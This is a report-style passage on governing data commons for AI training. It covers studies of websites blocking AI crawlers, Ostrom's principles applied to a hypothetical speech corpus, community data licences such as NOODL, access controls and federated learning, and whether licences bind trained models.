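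Longpre and colleagues studied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public text collections that developers use to train language models. They selected the 2,000 websites that contributed the most text to each collection, about 3,950 after accounting for overlap, and 10,000 random sites that appear in all three. They used archived copies to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and classified a token as restricted if its site barred at least one crawler run by an AI developer or a web archive.

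Restricted tokens rose from about 1% of the three collections in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and it reached nearly 45% for news sites in that group. The increase began just after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for their AI crawlers, which let site owners block those crawlers specifically. Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2% to 4% of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025.

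Later studies mostly count websites instead of tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines the million sites Chrome users visit most. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* covers the top 10,000 sites in a different popularity ranking. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) samples young software and finance companies. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports on a crawl of 3.4 million sites in the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany.

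| Websites | Date | What the study counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most visited | September 2025 | Blocks on OpenAI's training crawler | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Million most visited | September 2025 | Blocks on OpenAI's training crawler | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 3,668 news outlets | September 2025 | Blocks on OpenAI's training crawler | 34.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
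| 6,368 of the 10,000 most popular | November 2026 | Blocks on OpenAI's training crawler | 16.8% | AnswerIndex |
| 569 start-ups | October 2026 | Blocks on any of seven AI training crawlers | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |
| Five national domains | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (Czech Republic) | Lawenda |

The rate depends mostly on which sites are counted. Popular sites and news publishers often block crawlers, while ordinary sites rarely do, and a start-up whose website exists to attract customers has little reason to hide it. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports a still higher rate, with 41.3% of the sites IPTC crawls blocking Common Crawl, the source of many training collections. These figures count sites, but a few big sites hold a large share of the tokens, so none of the figures shows whether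 the 2024 forecast came true.

A block does not always reflect a decision by the site's owner. Lawenda found that 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones came from the default settings of a platform or hosting company. Many of those owners may never have thought about AI training. Lawenda's national figures are probably somewhat low because the site lists came from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block it. In a random sample from the Slovak registry, 4.30% opted out.

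In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how much performance a developer loses by respecting websites' opt-outs. They trained one language model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, and another on the same collection without the sites that had opted out by January 2025, which held 8% of the tokens. The models scored about the same on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, averaging 42.5% with the full collection and 42.8% with the reduced one. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well made almost no difference, probably because other sites repeat the same facts. But adding the blocked medical sites back late in training noticeably improved the model's medical knowledge.

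The models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and for the general tests they were trained on only part of the collection. Losing the 8% would probably matter more to a developer who needed every available token. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found no decline in the educational quality of newly collected web text, though the share from news outlets with high factual standards fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between 2020 and 2025. So far, enclosure is a stronger reason to pool medical research than to pool general text.

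### The data winter and the broken bargain

Stefaan Verhulst, a co-founder of the GovLab, sees AI scraping as one cause of a wider decline that he calls a "data winter", a name that recalls the "AI winters" in which AI research stagnated. He warned in *Are we entering a Data Winter?* (2024) that the push for open data was in trouble. In *The emergence of a data winter*, he lists eight causes, including government cutbacks, more cautious institutions, companies that close their data, and data holders who hoard their data because of generative AI.

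By this reasoning, AI developers copied openly available material without asking, and the people who held it felt exploited and shut everyone out, including researchers who had done nothing wrong. The GovLab fears that developers will then build biased tools that do little for society's needs. A data commons would give a library or hospital an option between publishing its data to everyone and locking it up. This could work if the holder closed its data because it couldn't control who used it, but it would do little if a ministry stopped publishing statistics to save money. The robots.txt studies also cover only part of Verhulst's list, so they can't show that data in general is becoming harder to get.

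In October 2026, Creative Commons and Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns for an open internet, made a related argument about the web. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) describes an old bargain in which creators and publishers supplied content, and platforms credited them and sent them visitors. An AI system that answers users' questions itself sends fewer visitors, so publishers get less in return.

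Macpherson and Tumadóttir argue that both AI companies and rights holders are enclosing data. They use "extractive enclosure" to describe AI companies signing exclusive licences, suing competitors that scrape, and sometimes ignoring robots.txt. Rights holders respond with "defensive enclosure", such as blocking, lawsuits and stricter licences. In *From Signals to Infrastructure*, Tumadóttir and Pearson give the example of open-access publishers who now recommend a licence that forbids commercial use and adaptations. Macpherson and Tumadóttir warn of a new bargain that suits large AI developers and rights holders but leaves everybody else out. They propose principles for avoiding this, and want policymakers to reward or, where necessary, require changes by both groups.

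The Wall Street Journal shows what such a bargain might look like. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that since May the paper has used its robots.txt file to disallow all crawlers except about 60 on an approved list. Three of those belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with the paper's parent company. A university team without a deal would have to negotiate one. Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publisher sites block crawlers by default. Still, the temptation to charge crawlers is widespread enough that by the end of 2025 even Creative Commons had cautiously begun to engage with a standard for doing so, according to Tech Policy Press' *Abundance vs scarcity*.

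In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, a commentary on the proposal, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) argues that there never was a bargain. Most people online are just talking to each other, he writes, and new terms would favour institutions over people who want to share their work without legal complications. He is right about hobbyists who never expected anything in return, but many publishers did rely on visitors from search engines, and they are the ones now closing their sites.

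Even contributors who expect no payment may stop contributing. In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth (2023) warned that people who get answers from an AI system may stop visiting sites such as Wikipedia, and so stop helping to write them. Machine-written text of uncertain quality could also fill the web and end up in later training data. Huang and Siddarth acknowledged that researchers had barely studied these effects.

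### From more data to public benefit

A successful pool gives more people access to more data. The public benefits only if someone then makes something useful from the data and people use the result. That requires computing power, skills and deployment, which pooling does not supply.

The 20 hospitals could probably train a tumour detector on fairly modest computers, but a competitive language model needs far more computing power. Tarkowski, in *A data pathway to building public AI*, describes Europe's 13 planned or existing AI Factories, public computing centres that average 25,000 specialised processors. He argues that shared data must come with public computing and a first-rate open model, because otherwise the data will mostly help companies that already have both. He offers no measurements, but the Apertus project, for which Hernández-Cano and colleagues list 16 people under infrastructure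 alone, gives some idea of the effort involved.

Skills also matter after the data is pooled. In *Legitimate data access* (2026), a commentary for the think tank CEPS, Verhulst argues that laws and data portals achieve little without professional stewards who can connect researchers to the right data and negotiate its use. The Open Data Institute says in a blog post, *The infrastructure we can’t afford to overlook in the race for AI*, that governments need similar skills to use AI in public services.

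Deployment can matter more than the quality of the tool. Suppose a detector catches 80% of tumours, hospitals run it on half of the patients who have tumours, and 70% of the patients it identifies get treatment in time. Then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28% of patients with tumours get timely treatment because of the detector. If more data raised the detection rate to 85%, that share would rise to about 30%. If hospitals instead kept the old tool and ran it on 60% of these patients, it would rise to nearly 34%. Stuart Russell's long-delayed software for detecting nuclear tests had a similar deployment problem.

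Somebody could also use the tool against the public's interest. An insurer might use the same scans to decide whose premiums to raise, and a larger pool of data would improve its predictions too.

Verhulst advises starting with the question that the data should answer, because data policy has too often released datasets without one. If the hospitals want to know whether an existing tool is safe for their patients, they may lack only the pooled data, since they already have the tool, computers that can run it and doctors who would act on the answer. An archive that pools recordings of a rare language before finding a developer still needs one, along with money for computing and speakers who want the product. The recordings may still be worth sharing because, as Tarkowski notes, shared data has value beyond AI.

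## What governance rules does a data commons need?

If the archive of rare-language recordings does find a developer, someone still has to decide whether the developer may use them, check how it uses them, and respond if it breaks its promises. Ostrom's eight design principles are the usual starting point for such rules. Newer guides for data commons follow them to different degrees, and the Version 1.0 framework doesn't cover penalties or appeals. A proposal for public data commons would have the state take over many of these decisions. The state could then obtain data that companies would never volunteer, but the community would have less control.

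### Ostrom's eight design principles

Ostrom published the principles in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. She drew them from field studies of irrigation systems, inshore fisheries, mountain pastures and forests that groups of users managed themselves, some for centuries. Garrido-Merchán notes that the groups that failed tended to violate the principles.

The principles describe what successful rules have in common, so two groups can follow the same principle with different rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a family could graze only as many cows on the shared mountain pasture as it could feed through the winter. A fishing village needs a different kind of limit. Ostrom warned against using her findings as a blueprint. The table restates each principle alongside the decision it would require from the organisers of a collection of speech recordings.

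| Design principle | In plain words | What the organisers must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the group shares and who may use it | Who is a member, and what belongs to the collection |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on use suit the resource and match what people put in | What users owe in return for access |
| Collective choice | Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them | Who votes on a company's request |
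| Monitoring | The people who check on use are users themselves or answer to the users | Who checks what the company does |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and grow with the offence | What happens at a first breach and at a third |
| Conflict resolution | People can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and nearby | Who hears appeals |
| Right to organise | The authorities let the group make its own rules | Whether the host institution must respect the members' decisions |
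| Nested levels | In a large system, small groups decide local matters and wider bodies decide shared ones | Which decisions belong to speakers of each dialect |

Garrido-Merchán argues that collective choice is the main feature that distinguishes a commons from other arrangements. Owners set the rules in a firm, and a regulator's rules come from statute.

Some evidence suggests that the principles matter for data too. *Embedding European values in data governance* (Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz, 2021) cites research on scientists who shared data with each other. The successful cases largely followed the principles. In the few cases with serious conflict, the boundaries and rules of use were unclear, and people had little influence on collective decisions. But scientists in one research community have reasons to stay on good terms, so these findings may not apply to a company and several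 hundred volunteers.

Overuse is mostly not a concern in a data commons, so the harder task for its rules is to get people to contribute and keep contributing. Limits on use mainly protect contributors, who may otherwise stop contributing.

### A speech corpus for a regional language

Suppose 600 volunteers have recorded 300 hours of a regional language for a university library, which stores the recordings and their transcripts in a collection called a speech corpus. A company asks for a copy to build a voice assistant that understands the language.

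The volunteers first have to decide who is a member. If only people who have made recordings count, the commons leaves out those who typed the transcripts and speakers who never took part but would use the assistant. If every speaker counts, nobody can draw up a list of voters. One compromise is to admit anyone who has recorded or transcribed at least ten minutes of speech, and to give other speakers a few representatives. The members also have to decide what the pool contains. The recordings and transcripts clearly belong to it, but a model trained on them might not.

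If members got one vote for each hour they recorded, 30 enthusiasts who recorded 160 of the 300 hours could outvote the other 570 volunteers. One vote per member avoids this, but if only 50 members come to a meeting, 26 of them can decide for all 600. And few members would want to attend a meeting every time a student asks for recordings.

A council of nine could handle ordinary requests. The volunteers would elect five of its members, the university would appoint two, and local schools and a language association would choose two to represent speakers who have not contributed. All members would vote on any use outside the corpus's stated purpose of helping people learn and use the language.

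Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Data Commons*, a template contract, divides the work similarly. An operator maintains the database, as the library would here, and takes direction from a committee of contributors' representatives. Data Commons NZ's *Community governance protocol* recommends a constitution in which the members agree who makes which decisions. It also proposes drawing leaders from the people actively developing the commons. This rewards their effort, but in the speech corpus it would leave the speakers, for whom the council reserves two seats, out of the leadership.

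The company wants to use the recordings to train speech recognition software and to create synthetic voices that sound like particular volunteers. The council approves the first use because it fits the purpose. A majority vote is not enough to approve the second, because volunteers who voted against it could still hear their own voices in the product. The council should refuse it unless each volunteer whose voice would be imitated agrees separately.

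The company's use of the data is harder to check than a herder's use of a pasture, where neighbours can count the cows. The library could put a few different invented sentences in each user's copy, so that it could trace a leak to its source. This would not detect misuse inside the company, so the company would also have to report each year on what it had trained and let an auditor inspect its records. The auditor should answer to the council rather than the university's business office, which might not want to offend a company that also funds research. Volunteers can help by trying the company's products and listening for voices they know.

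If the company sends its first annual report two months late, the council writes to it and gives it 30 days to correct the problem. After a second breach, the council withholds new recordings for six months. After a third, it ends the agreement, orders the company to delete its copies and publishes the reason. If the company secretly sells a volunteer's cloned voice, the council should skip the early steps.

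Mild penalties suit people who have made a mistake and want to remain in the group, but they may not deter a company that could profit from a breach nobody notices. Let G be what the company gains from a breach, p the probability that the council finds out, and F the cost of the penalty to the company. If the company cares only about money, the penalty deters it when

p × F > G

If the company would gain €50,000 from a breach and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty has to cost it more than €250,000 to deter it. Losing access to future recordings is unlikely to cost that much, because the company already has 300 hours of recordings. It may secretly keep its copy after the council expels it, unlike an expelled herder, who loses the pasture. The contract therefore needs substantial damages for serious breaches, unless the company can train on the library's computers without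 taking a copy.

The company may feel that the council has treated it unfairly, and a volunteer may object to a use the council approved. Both need a way to appeal that costs less than going to court. A panel of three people who don't sit on the council could hear these appeals. The volunteers would elect one member, the university would appoint another, and the third would come from another archive. The panel would charge nothing and decide within 30 days, and either side could still go to court afterwards.

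These rules have little force unless the university accepts them, because it controls the server. A new rector could sign a deal with the company without asking the council. The university should agree in writing to follow the council's decisions unless the law forbids it. The law also limits what the members can decide. For instance, where the corpus relies on volunteers' consent, EU law lets a volunteer withdraw that consent even if the other 599 want to keep the recording.

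The corpus might also need more than one level of decision-making. If the people of one valley speak a distinct dialect, they could decide on requests to use their own recordings and leave storage and contracts to the council. Similarly, several regional language communities could share a standard contract while each kept its own council.

### Three guides to the rules

*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) follows Ostrom most closely. It adapts all eight of her principles to data and adds questions for organisers to answer. Some questions help evaluate a commons as a whole, while others help design its parts, since money, volunteers' time and behaviour on an online forum need rules as much as the data does. The Mozilla Foundation, which also publishes the framework, calls it a work in progress.

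Several of these adapted rules would directly help the speech corpus. Monitoring covers how people produce the data as well as how they use it, so someone should check that each recording matches its transcript. Penalties should reflect intent and harm, so selling a cloned voice should carry a heavier penalty than sending a late report. Organisers should also state which disputes they will settle themselves and which should go to court.

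Ruhaak and colleagues leave the specific governance rules open. Members might vote on important questions or elect representatives, and a commons might share its data openly, keep most of it private or sell insights from it. This flexibility is reasonable, but their requirement for participation is weaker than Ostrom's. They want people affected by a decision to have "a way of influencing" it, which a suggestion box might satisfy. Ostrom wants most of those people to be able to take part in changing the rules.

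Ruhaak and colleagues also depart from Ostrom on the right to organise. For Ostrom, this means that governments do not challenge a group's right to set up its own institutions. Ruhaak and colleagues mainly use it to encourage organisers to check that their decisions comply with laws such as data protection rules. The advice is sensible, but it places the obligation on the group instead of on governments.

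Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, wrote six principles of their own for the think tank Open Future:

- Share as much as possible while keeping necessary restrictions.
- Document the data and be open about where it came from.
- Respect the choices of the people whom the data describes and of those who created it.
- Protect the commons, including the people who work on it.
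- Keep the quality of the data high.
- Set up a trusted institution and involve the community.

Tarkowski and Warso address some problems that Ostrom's farmers and fishers did not have. They want fair pay and conditions for workers who label data, and they expect companies that profit from a commons to give something back. They also want to keep AI-generated material from polluting it. The library would therefore have to stop people from submitting synthetic speech as a volunteer's recording, since a model trained on such speech could learn another system's mistakes.

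Tarkowski and Warso want the trusted institution to manage access, monitor use, enforce licences, provide computing power and money, and negotiate with AI developers. They are much less specific about the community, which should manage the data "in some capacity". The community may be a precisely defined group or, more loosely, the people with a stake in the data. Tarkowski and Warso call for democratic oversight but do not explain how the community could overrule the institution. They also set out no scale of penalties or route of appeal. A university that ran the speech corpus itself and occasionally consulted an advisory group of volunteers could plausibly claim to meet all six principles.

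One of their examples, Te Hiku Media, suggests a way round this. The Māori non-profit collected donated voice recordings to build language tools, and wrote its own licence to combine open sharing with communal control. The trusted institution in this case comes from the community. The volunteers in the speech corpus could similarly form an association that holds the rights to the recordings and employs the library as its operator. The association would need money and people willing to run it, both of which the university already has.

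The GovLab's blueprint is more of a procedure than a set of rules. Organisers first find out what AI developers need, what data is available and what a workable prototype might look like. They then negotiate the governance agreement before building the commons and making sure everyone has an incentive to do their part. Finally, they evaluate how the commons is working and make changes. Regular review would be useful for the speech corpus, whose founders might have agreed on the rules before anyone could convincingly clone a voice.

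In outline, the blueprint leaves the agreement's terms to the people who negotiate it. This may work well for two libraries of similar size, but a company's lawyers would have a large advantage over volunteers who had never seen a data contract. The GovLab's *Reimagining Data Governance for AI* (2025), a project with France's development agency, focuses more on such differences in power. It starts from the problem that people in low- and middle-income countries often have little say in how others reuse their data, and little recourse when this harms them. According to The Living Library, the resulting report includes a questionnaire, contract clauses that communities can adapt and recommendations for enforcement.

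The organisers of the speech corpus could use all three guides together. They could follow the GovLab's stages to bring everyone together, use the questions from Ruhaak and colleagues to write the rules, and then use Tarkowski and Warso's list to check that they have considered labour and synthetic speech.

### How the six layers compare

The six layers of the Version 1.0 framework, from storage at the bottom to education at the top, only partly overlap with Ostrom's principles. This comparison uses the layers as Gasser presented them in Geneva, according to the ITU transcript.

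| Design principle | Closest part of the framework | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The data layer sorts kinds and sources of data | Who is a member |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The organisational layer covers incentives to share | What users owe in return |
| Collective choice | The top layer includes work with local communities | Who votes |
| Monitoring | Labels tell users about a dataset's origin and limits | Who checks on the users |
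| Graduated sanctions | None | Any penalty for a breach |
| Conflict resolution | None | Any way to appeal |
| Right to organise | The law and policy layer covers rules that help or hinder sharing | Whether the authorities respect the group's own rules |
| Nested levels | Interoperability connects separate projects | Which level decides what |

Some speakers at the Geneva session discussed public participation. Boyomo wanted everyone to be able to take part in designing a city's digital services. The United Arab Emirates' minister for AI described plans for a survey, lasting four to six months or more, to learn which data citizens consider extremely private and which they would be willing to share. However, a survey does not give citizens a vote on what happens to their data.

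Sanctions and appeals are the clearest gaps. If the organisers of the speech corpus worked through the six layers, they would probably have a reliable server, well-labelled recordings, legal advice and a training course for volunteers, but they would still have no agreed response when the company sold a cloned voice.

Gasser presented the layers as a guide rather than a constitution, and ITU quotes him describing them as "such a taxonomy or roadmap". A guide to what a commons needs can be useful without setting voting rules for each one. A project on satellite images and one on hospital records would also need quite different procedures. Ostrom's principles, meanwhile, don't cover file formats, labels or whether people understand AI. An organiser could use the framework to list the jobs and the principles to decide who controls them.

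This defence explains why the framework has no voting procedure or table of fines, but not fully why it leaves out governing. Settling disputes is a function of a commons, just as storing data is, and the framework could have included it without prescribing how to do it. The fifth layer covers laws and institutions, but Gasser's examples were mostly rules imposed from outside the commons, such as copyright and privacy law.

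### Public data commons

The rules described so far apply only to parties that agree to them. A company whose voice assistant is already popular might have far more than 300 hours of speech in the regional language, and no reason to share it with the volunteers. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz want public bodies to be able to deal with such companies.

Zygmuntowski and colleagues compare four models of data governance by who controls the data and who gains from it. In the first, individuals control their own data and can sell it. The researchers reject this model because people bargain with large companies on unequal terms, and because data about one person often reveals something about others. If your friends have already sold data that reveals your habits, a buyer has less reason to pay you for yours. In the second model, businesses exchange data as partners, mainly for private gain. In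 the third, data cooperatives aim to benefit the public, but the researchers doubt that cooperatives can grow large enough to challenge the dominant companies.

They favour a public data commons, which they define as a trusted space for sharing data in the public interest. A public body acts as its custodian, setting and enforcing the rules and objectives and giving the other parties ways to participate. It can bring in those parties by "inviting or mandating" them, so it could order a company to share data. France already had such a mandate in a 2016 law that requires private companies to open certain categories of data of public interest, such as data from public contracts.

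Open Future turned the idea into a proposal for the EU's Data Act while legislators were still debating the bill. In *Public data commons*, Tarkowski and Vogelezang (2022) argue that data and the ability to benefit from it are unevenly distributed. The draft law let public authorities demand company data only in public emergencies and cases of exceptional need, which Tarkowski and Vogelezang thought too narrow. They wanted a new body, which Open Future calls the European Public Data Commons, to receive data from companies and act as a clearinghouse for it.

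The proposal has made little progress in EU law. According to Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?*, the Data Act, which became applicable on 12 September 2025, still limited businesses' duty to share data with governments to cases of "exceptional need". The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws, would further restrict such sharing to a last resort.

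*Public Data Commons as a Policy Framework for the Data Impact Hub* (Tarkowski, 2023), a paper for the United Nations University, adapts the model for multilateral institutions. It outlines a shared data hub and a "Mutual Commitment Framework". The UN cannot order a company to hand over data as the EU can, so its version would presumably depend on promises from governments and companies.

A public data commons departs from self-government because the custodian's authority comes from the state, not from the people who supply or use the data. Zygmuntowski and colleagues connect their design to five of Ostrom's principles. For clear boundaries, they suggest sending algorithms to the data so the data need not leave. For graduated sanctions, they suggest rising fines and a list of banned users. Their overview does not include conflict resolution, nested levels or the right to organise. The right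 to organise is the hardest to fit into their model because it protects a group from interference by public authorities, and here a public authority runs the commons.

If sharing were compulsory, a ministry could order the company to contribute its recordings to the speech corpus, subject to privacy law, which the volunteers could never do. But it could also order the university to put the volunteers' recordings into a national pool, even if the council had voted against it. If the speakers belonged to a minority with reasons to distrust the government, many would probably stop recording. The law could reduce this risk by applying the duty only to large companies and letting volunteers' own councils govern their collections, an arrangement close to Ostrom's nested levels.

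The model then depends on how well the public body behaves. Zygmuntowski and colleagues rely on democratic oversight and participation by the other parties, which they hope will stop any dominant organisation, public or private, from rigging the system. They admit that the model needs further exploration. One of their own examples, which they present as a failure of current data governance, also shows that a public custodian can fail. The Royal Free, a public hospital trust in London, gave Google's sister company DeepMind the details of 1.6 million patients without adequate data protection or clarity about how the data would be used.

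## On what terms can the data be shared?

A data commons can control how people use its data mainly through licences, which set out what users may do, and access controls, which limit what they are able to do. Licences are cheap, but in both the United States and the European Union, a developer can sometimes lawfully train on data without following its licence. Access controls are harder to get around, though they make the data less useful to everyone. When data concerns a whole group, such as the speakers of a language, the commons also has to decide whose permission it needs.

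### Standard open licences

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise break the law or infringe someone's rights. Creative Commons, a non-profit, publishes the best-known open licences, and dataset creators commonly use four of its tools:

- CC0, from 2009, gives up the creator's rights as far as the law allows, which in effect puts the data in the public domain.
- CC BY permits any use as long as the user credits the creator.
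- CC BY-SA adds a share-alike condition, so anyone who shares an adapted version must put it under the same licence.
- CC BY-NC requires credit and forbids use that is mainly for commercial gain.

The non-commercial condition applies to how the data is used, not who uses it, so a university that wants to sell a product built with the data needs separate permission. Whether a use is commercial is not always clear. A university might train a model for research and publish it, and a company might then build a product on that model without accessing the data.

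These licences give everyone the same terms. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) argue that this is unfair when users have very different resources. They draw on a case about copyright and blind readers, in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the law could not treat people as if they were in similar situations when they were not. A large technology company has the computers and staff to turn an African speech dataset into a product quickly, while a local start-up may still be looking for funding. In *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, Tarkowski (2026) adds that the company's product may then take the market before the start-up has one to sell.

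### Licences written for communities

Okorie and Omino designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) in 2024 to deal with this problem. It resembles CC BY-SA, but users outside developing countries must give the dataset's creators a benefit before using the data. A country counts as developing unless the World Bank classes it as high-income. The creators choose the benefit, which can be money, computing time, training or a share in the work.

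The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media took a stricter approach with its Kaitiakitanga licences, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. One covers Papa Reo, an interface that lets other software use Te Hiku's speech tools. According to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024), users must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text or speech. The agreement also prohibits anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about themselves.

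The table compares these licences for three possible users: a university in Germany, a start-up in Kenya and a large AI company in the United States. It does not account for exceptions in copyright law.

| Licence | German university | Kenyan start-up | Large US company |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Any use; owes nothing | Any use; owes nothing | Any use; owes nothing |
| CC BY | Any use; owes credit | Any use; owes credit | Any use; owes credit |
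| CC BY-SA | Any use; owes credit and must share adaptations on the same terms | Same as the university | Same as the university |
| CC BY-NC | Research and teaching; owes credit | Experiments, but no commercial product; owes credit | Same as the start-up |
| NOODL | Use after providing the agreed benefit; also owes credit and share-alike | Use and sharing within developing countries; owes credit and share-alike | Same as the university |
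| Kaitiakitanga (Papa Reo) | Only uses that the signed agreement allows; owes compliance with its terms | Same as the university | Same as the university |

NOODL's way of dividing countries has some odd results. The German university owes a benefit even if it only wants to study grammar. Tarkowski points out that a Chinese AI company doesn't owe one, because the licence treats China as a developing country. Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, wrote its own version, the Esethu licence, which distinguishes only between Africa and everywhere else. If a country stops qualifying as developing, its users have five years to comply with the new terms, according to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Kenya.

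It is also unclear whether the Kenyan start-up may sell a product at home. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside those countries. If so, the start-up could not sell a voice assistant to speakers of the language, who are probably its main customers. But Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. A start-up would be wise to get a written answer from the creators before it builds anything.

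As of April 2026, Tarkowski knew of only one dataset under NOODL, a speech collection in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. Its creators chose the licence in workshops led by Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University. It is too early to tell whether companies will provide the benefits or avoid the data. Enforcement is also uncertain. Okorie and Omino concede that creators may be unable to trace infringers once a dataset is publicly available.

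Special terms can also prevent a dataset from being officially recognized as a digital public good, a label for open resources that support the UN's development goals. Creative Commons' *Why Digital Public Goods, including AI, Should Depend on Open Data* explains that the standard for this label allows logins and registration but forbids access restrictions that discriminate by geography. NOODL would probably fail that test, although its creators see treating users differently as the fairer kind of openness.

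Licences can also conflict. For example, a developer can't merge a CC BY-SA dataset with a NOODL dataset and publish the result, because NOODL requires the developer to keep its benefit requirement and CC BY-SA forbids adding such restrictions.

### Controlling access

Garrido-Merchán argues that technical design governs an AI resource as much as its licence does. A licence works only if users follow it or someone enforces it, but a user who never receives a copy of the data can't pass it on.

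| Access method | What it protects against | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Very little, beyond what the licence forbids | Almost none |
| Registration | Anonymous misuse, if people give their real names | A short delay; some people won't sign up |
| Tiered access | Release of sensitive records to people who don't need them | Waiting for approval; many users see only part of the data |
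| Secure environment | Copying the data and using it elsewhere | Limited tools and computing; staff must check what leaves |
| Federated learning | Collecting everyone's raw data in one place | More complex training; nobody can inspect all the data |

The library with 300 hours of recordings in a regional language could combine several of these terms. It could publish the transcripts openly, after removing any names, and give the recordings to people who register and sign an agreement. It could keep the speakers' ages and home villages in a secure environment, because those details would make them easy to identify.

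Registration and approval take staff time. If 200 people apply each year and each application takes three hours, library staff spend 600 hours a year on them, about a third of a full-time job. Waiting for approval also affects some applicants more than others. A large company can wait two months, but a student with a thesis due in three months may choose a different topic.

In a secure environment, users analyze the data where it is held. OpenSAFELY, a system for studying patient records in England, works this way. Researchers write their code using dummy data, the system runs it on the real records, and they receive only the results. This works well for statistics, such as how many patients had a side effect, because staff can check a table before releasing it.

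Checking an AI model is more difficult because it can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them later, so a developer who takes the model away may also take some of the records. The steward can test whether the model reproduces known records, but the tests can miss some. The steward could instead keep the model inside the secure environment and let outsiders send it questions, which protects the records better but makes the model less useful for building products. Secure environments also need enough computing power for training, and many were built for statistical work.

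### Training without pooling the data

Federated learning avoids a central pool altogether. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google described the standard method in 2017. A coordinator sends the same model to every data holder, each holder trains it on its own data, and the holders send back their updated versions. The coordinator averages these, giving more weight to holders with more data, and sends out the new model for another round. For K holders, the average is

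w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / n

Here w₁ is the first holder's updated model, n₁ is the number of examples that holder has, and n is the total number of examples. Suppose one hospital has 100 scans and another has 300. After a round of training, one of the model's internal numbers is 0.60 at the first hospital and 0.52 at the second. The coordinator sets that number to (100 × 0.60 + 300 × 0.52) / 400 = 0.54, and does the same for every other number in the model.

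In 2022, Sarthak Pati and colleagues used federated learning to train a tumour-outlining tool on brain scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites. The tool performed considerably better than a model they had trained only on public scans. This suggests that hospitals can get much of the benefit of pooling data without handing over their records, at least for a well-defined task.

The method doesn't guarantee privacy, however. Researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates that holders send back. Holders can encrypt their updates so that the coordinator sees only the average, or add random noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. The holders still have to agree on labels, and nobody can look through the combined data for inconsistencies. Once training ends, whoever has the finished model can use it for other purposes unless the partners have agreed on limits.

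### Do the terms apply to a model?

Suppose a company trains a voice assistant on recordings under CC BY-SA. If the assistant's model counts as an adaptation of the recordings, the company must use the same licence if it distributes the model. If the model contains only patterns learned from the recordings, the company may have no obligations under the licence.

Courts have not settled whether a trained model counts as a copy of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so contained copies of them. The same month, the High Court in London ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training images, because it did not store them. Both were first rulings, on different laws and different facts. They suggest that memorisation matters, but a commons usually can't tell from the outside what a model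 has memorised.

Even if a model counts as an adaptation, a company can often avoid share-alike by never distributing it. Users of an online voice assistant, for example, receive its answers while the model stays on the company's servers. Tarkowski describes a similar gap in free software, where companies could run modified programs on their own servers without sharing the changes. Programmers responded with the Affero General Public License, which also applies when people use the software over a network. Standard Creative Commons licences have no such condition.

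A contract can include terms for models trained on the data. The library could require the company to credit the corpus in any product, use the model only for speech recognition, and delete it after a serious breach. Deletion is a realistic remedy. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with users' photos, after finding that the company had misled those users.

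However, a contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a registered user leaks the recordings and another company downloads them, the library can sue the user for breach of contract but would have to rely on copyright or privacy law against the company. A copyright licence reaches further because copyright applies to everyone, but it controls only uses that require the owner's permission.

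Some data has little copyright protection. The crop reports that farmers send in by phone are mostly facts, such as "maize, at these coordinates, on 3 June", and copyright doesn't cover facts. EU law, unlike US law, gives a separate right to those who invest substantially in a database, and the current Creative Commons licences cover that right.

### Fair use in the United States

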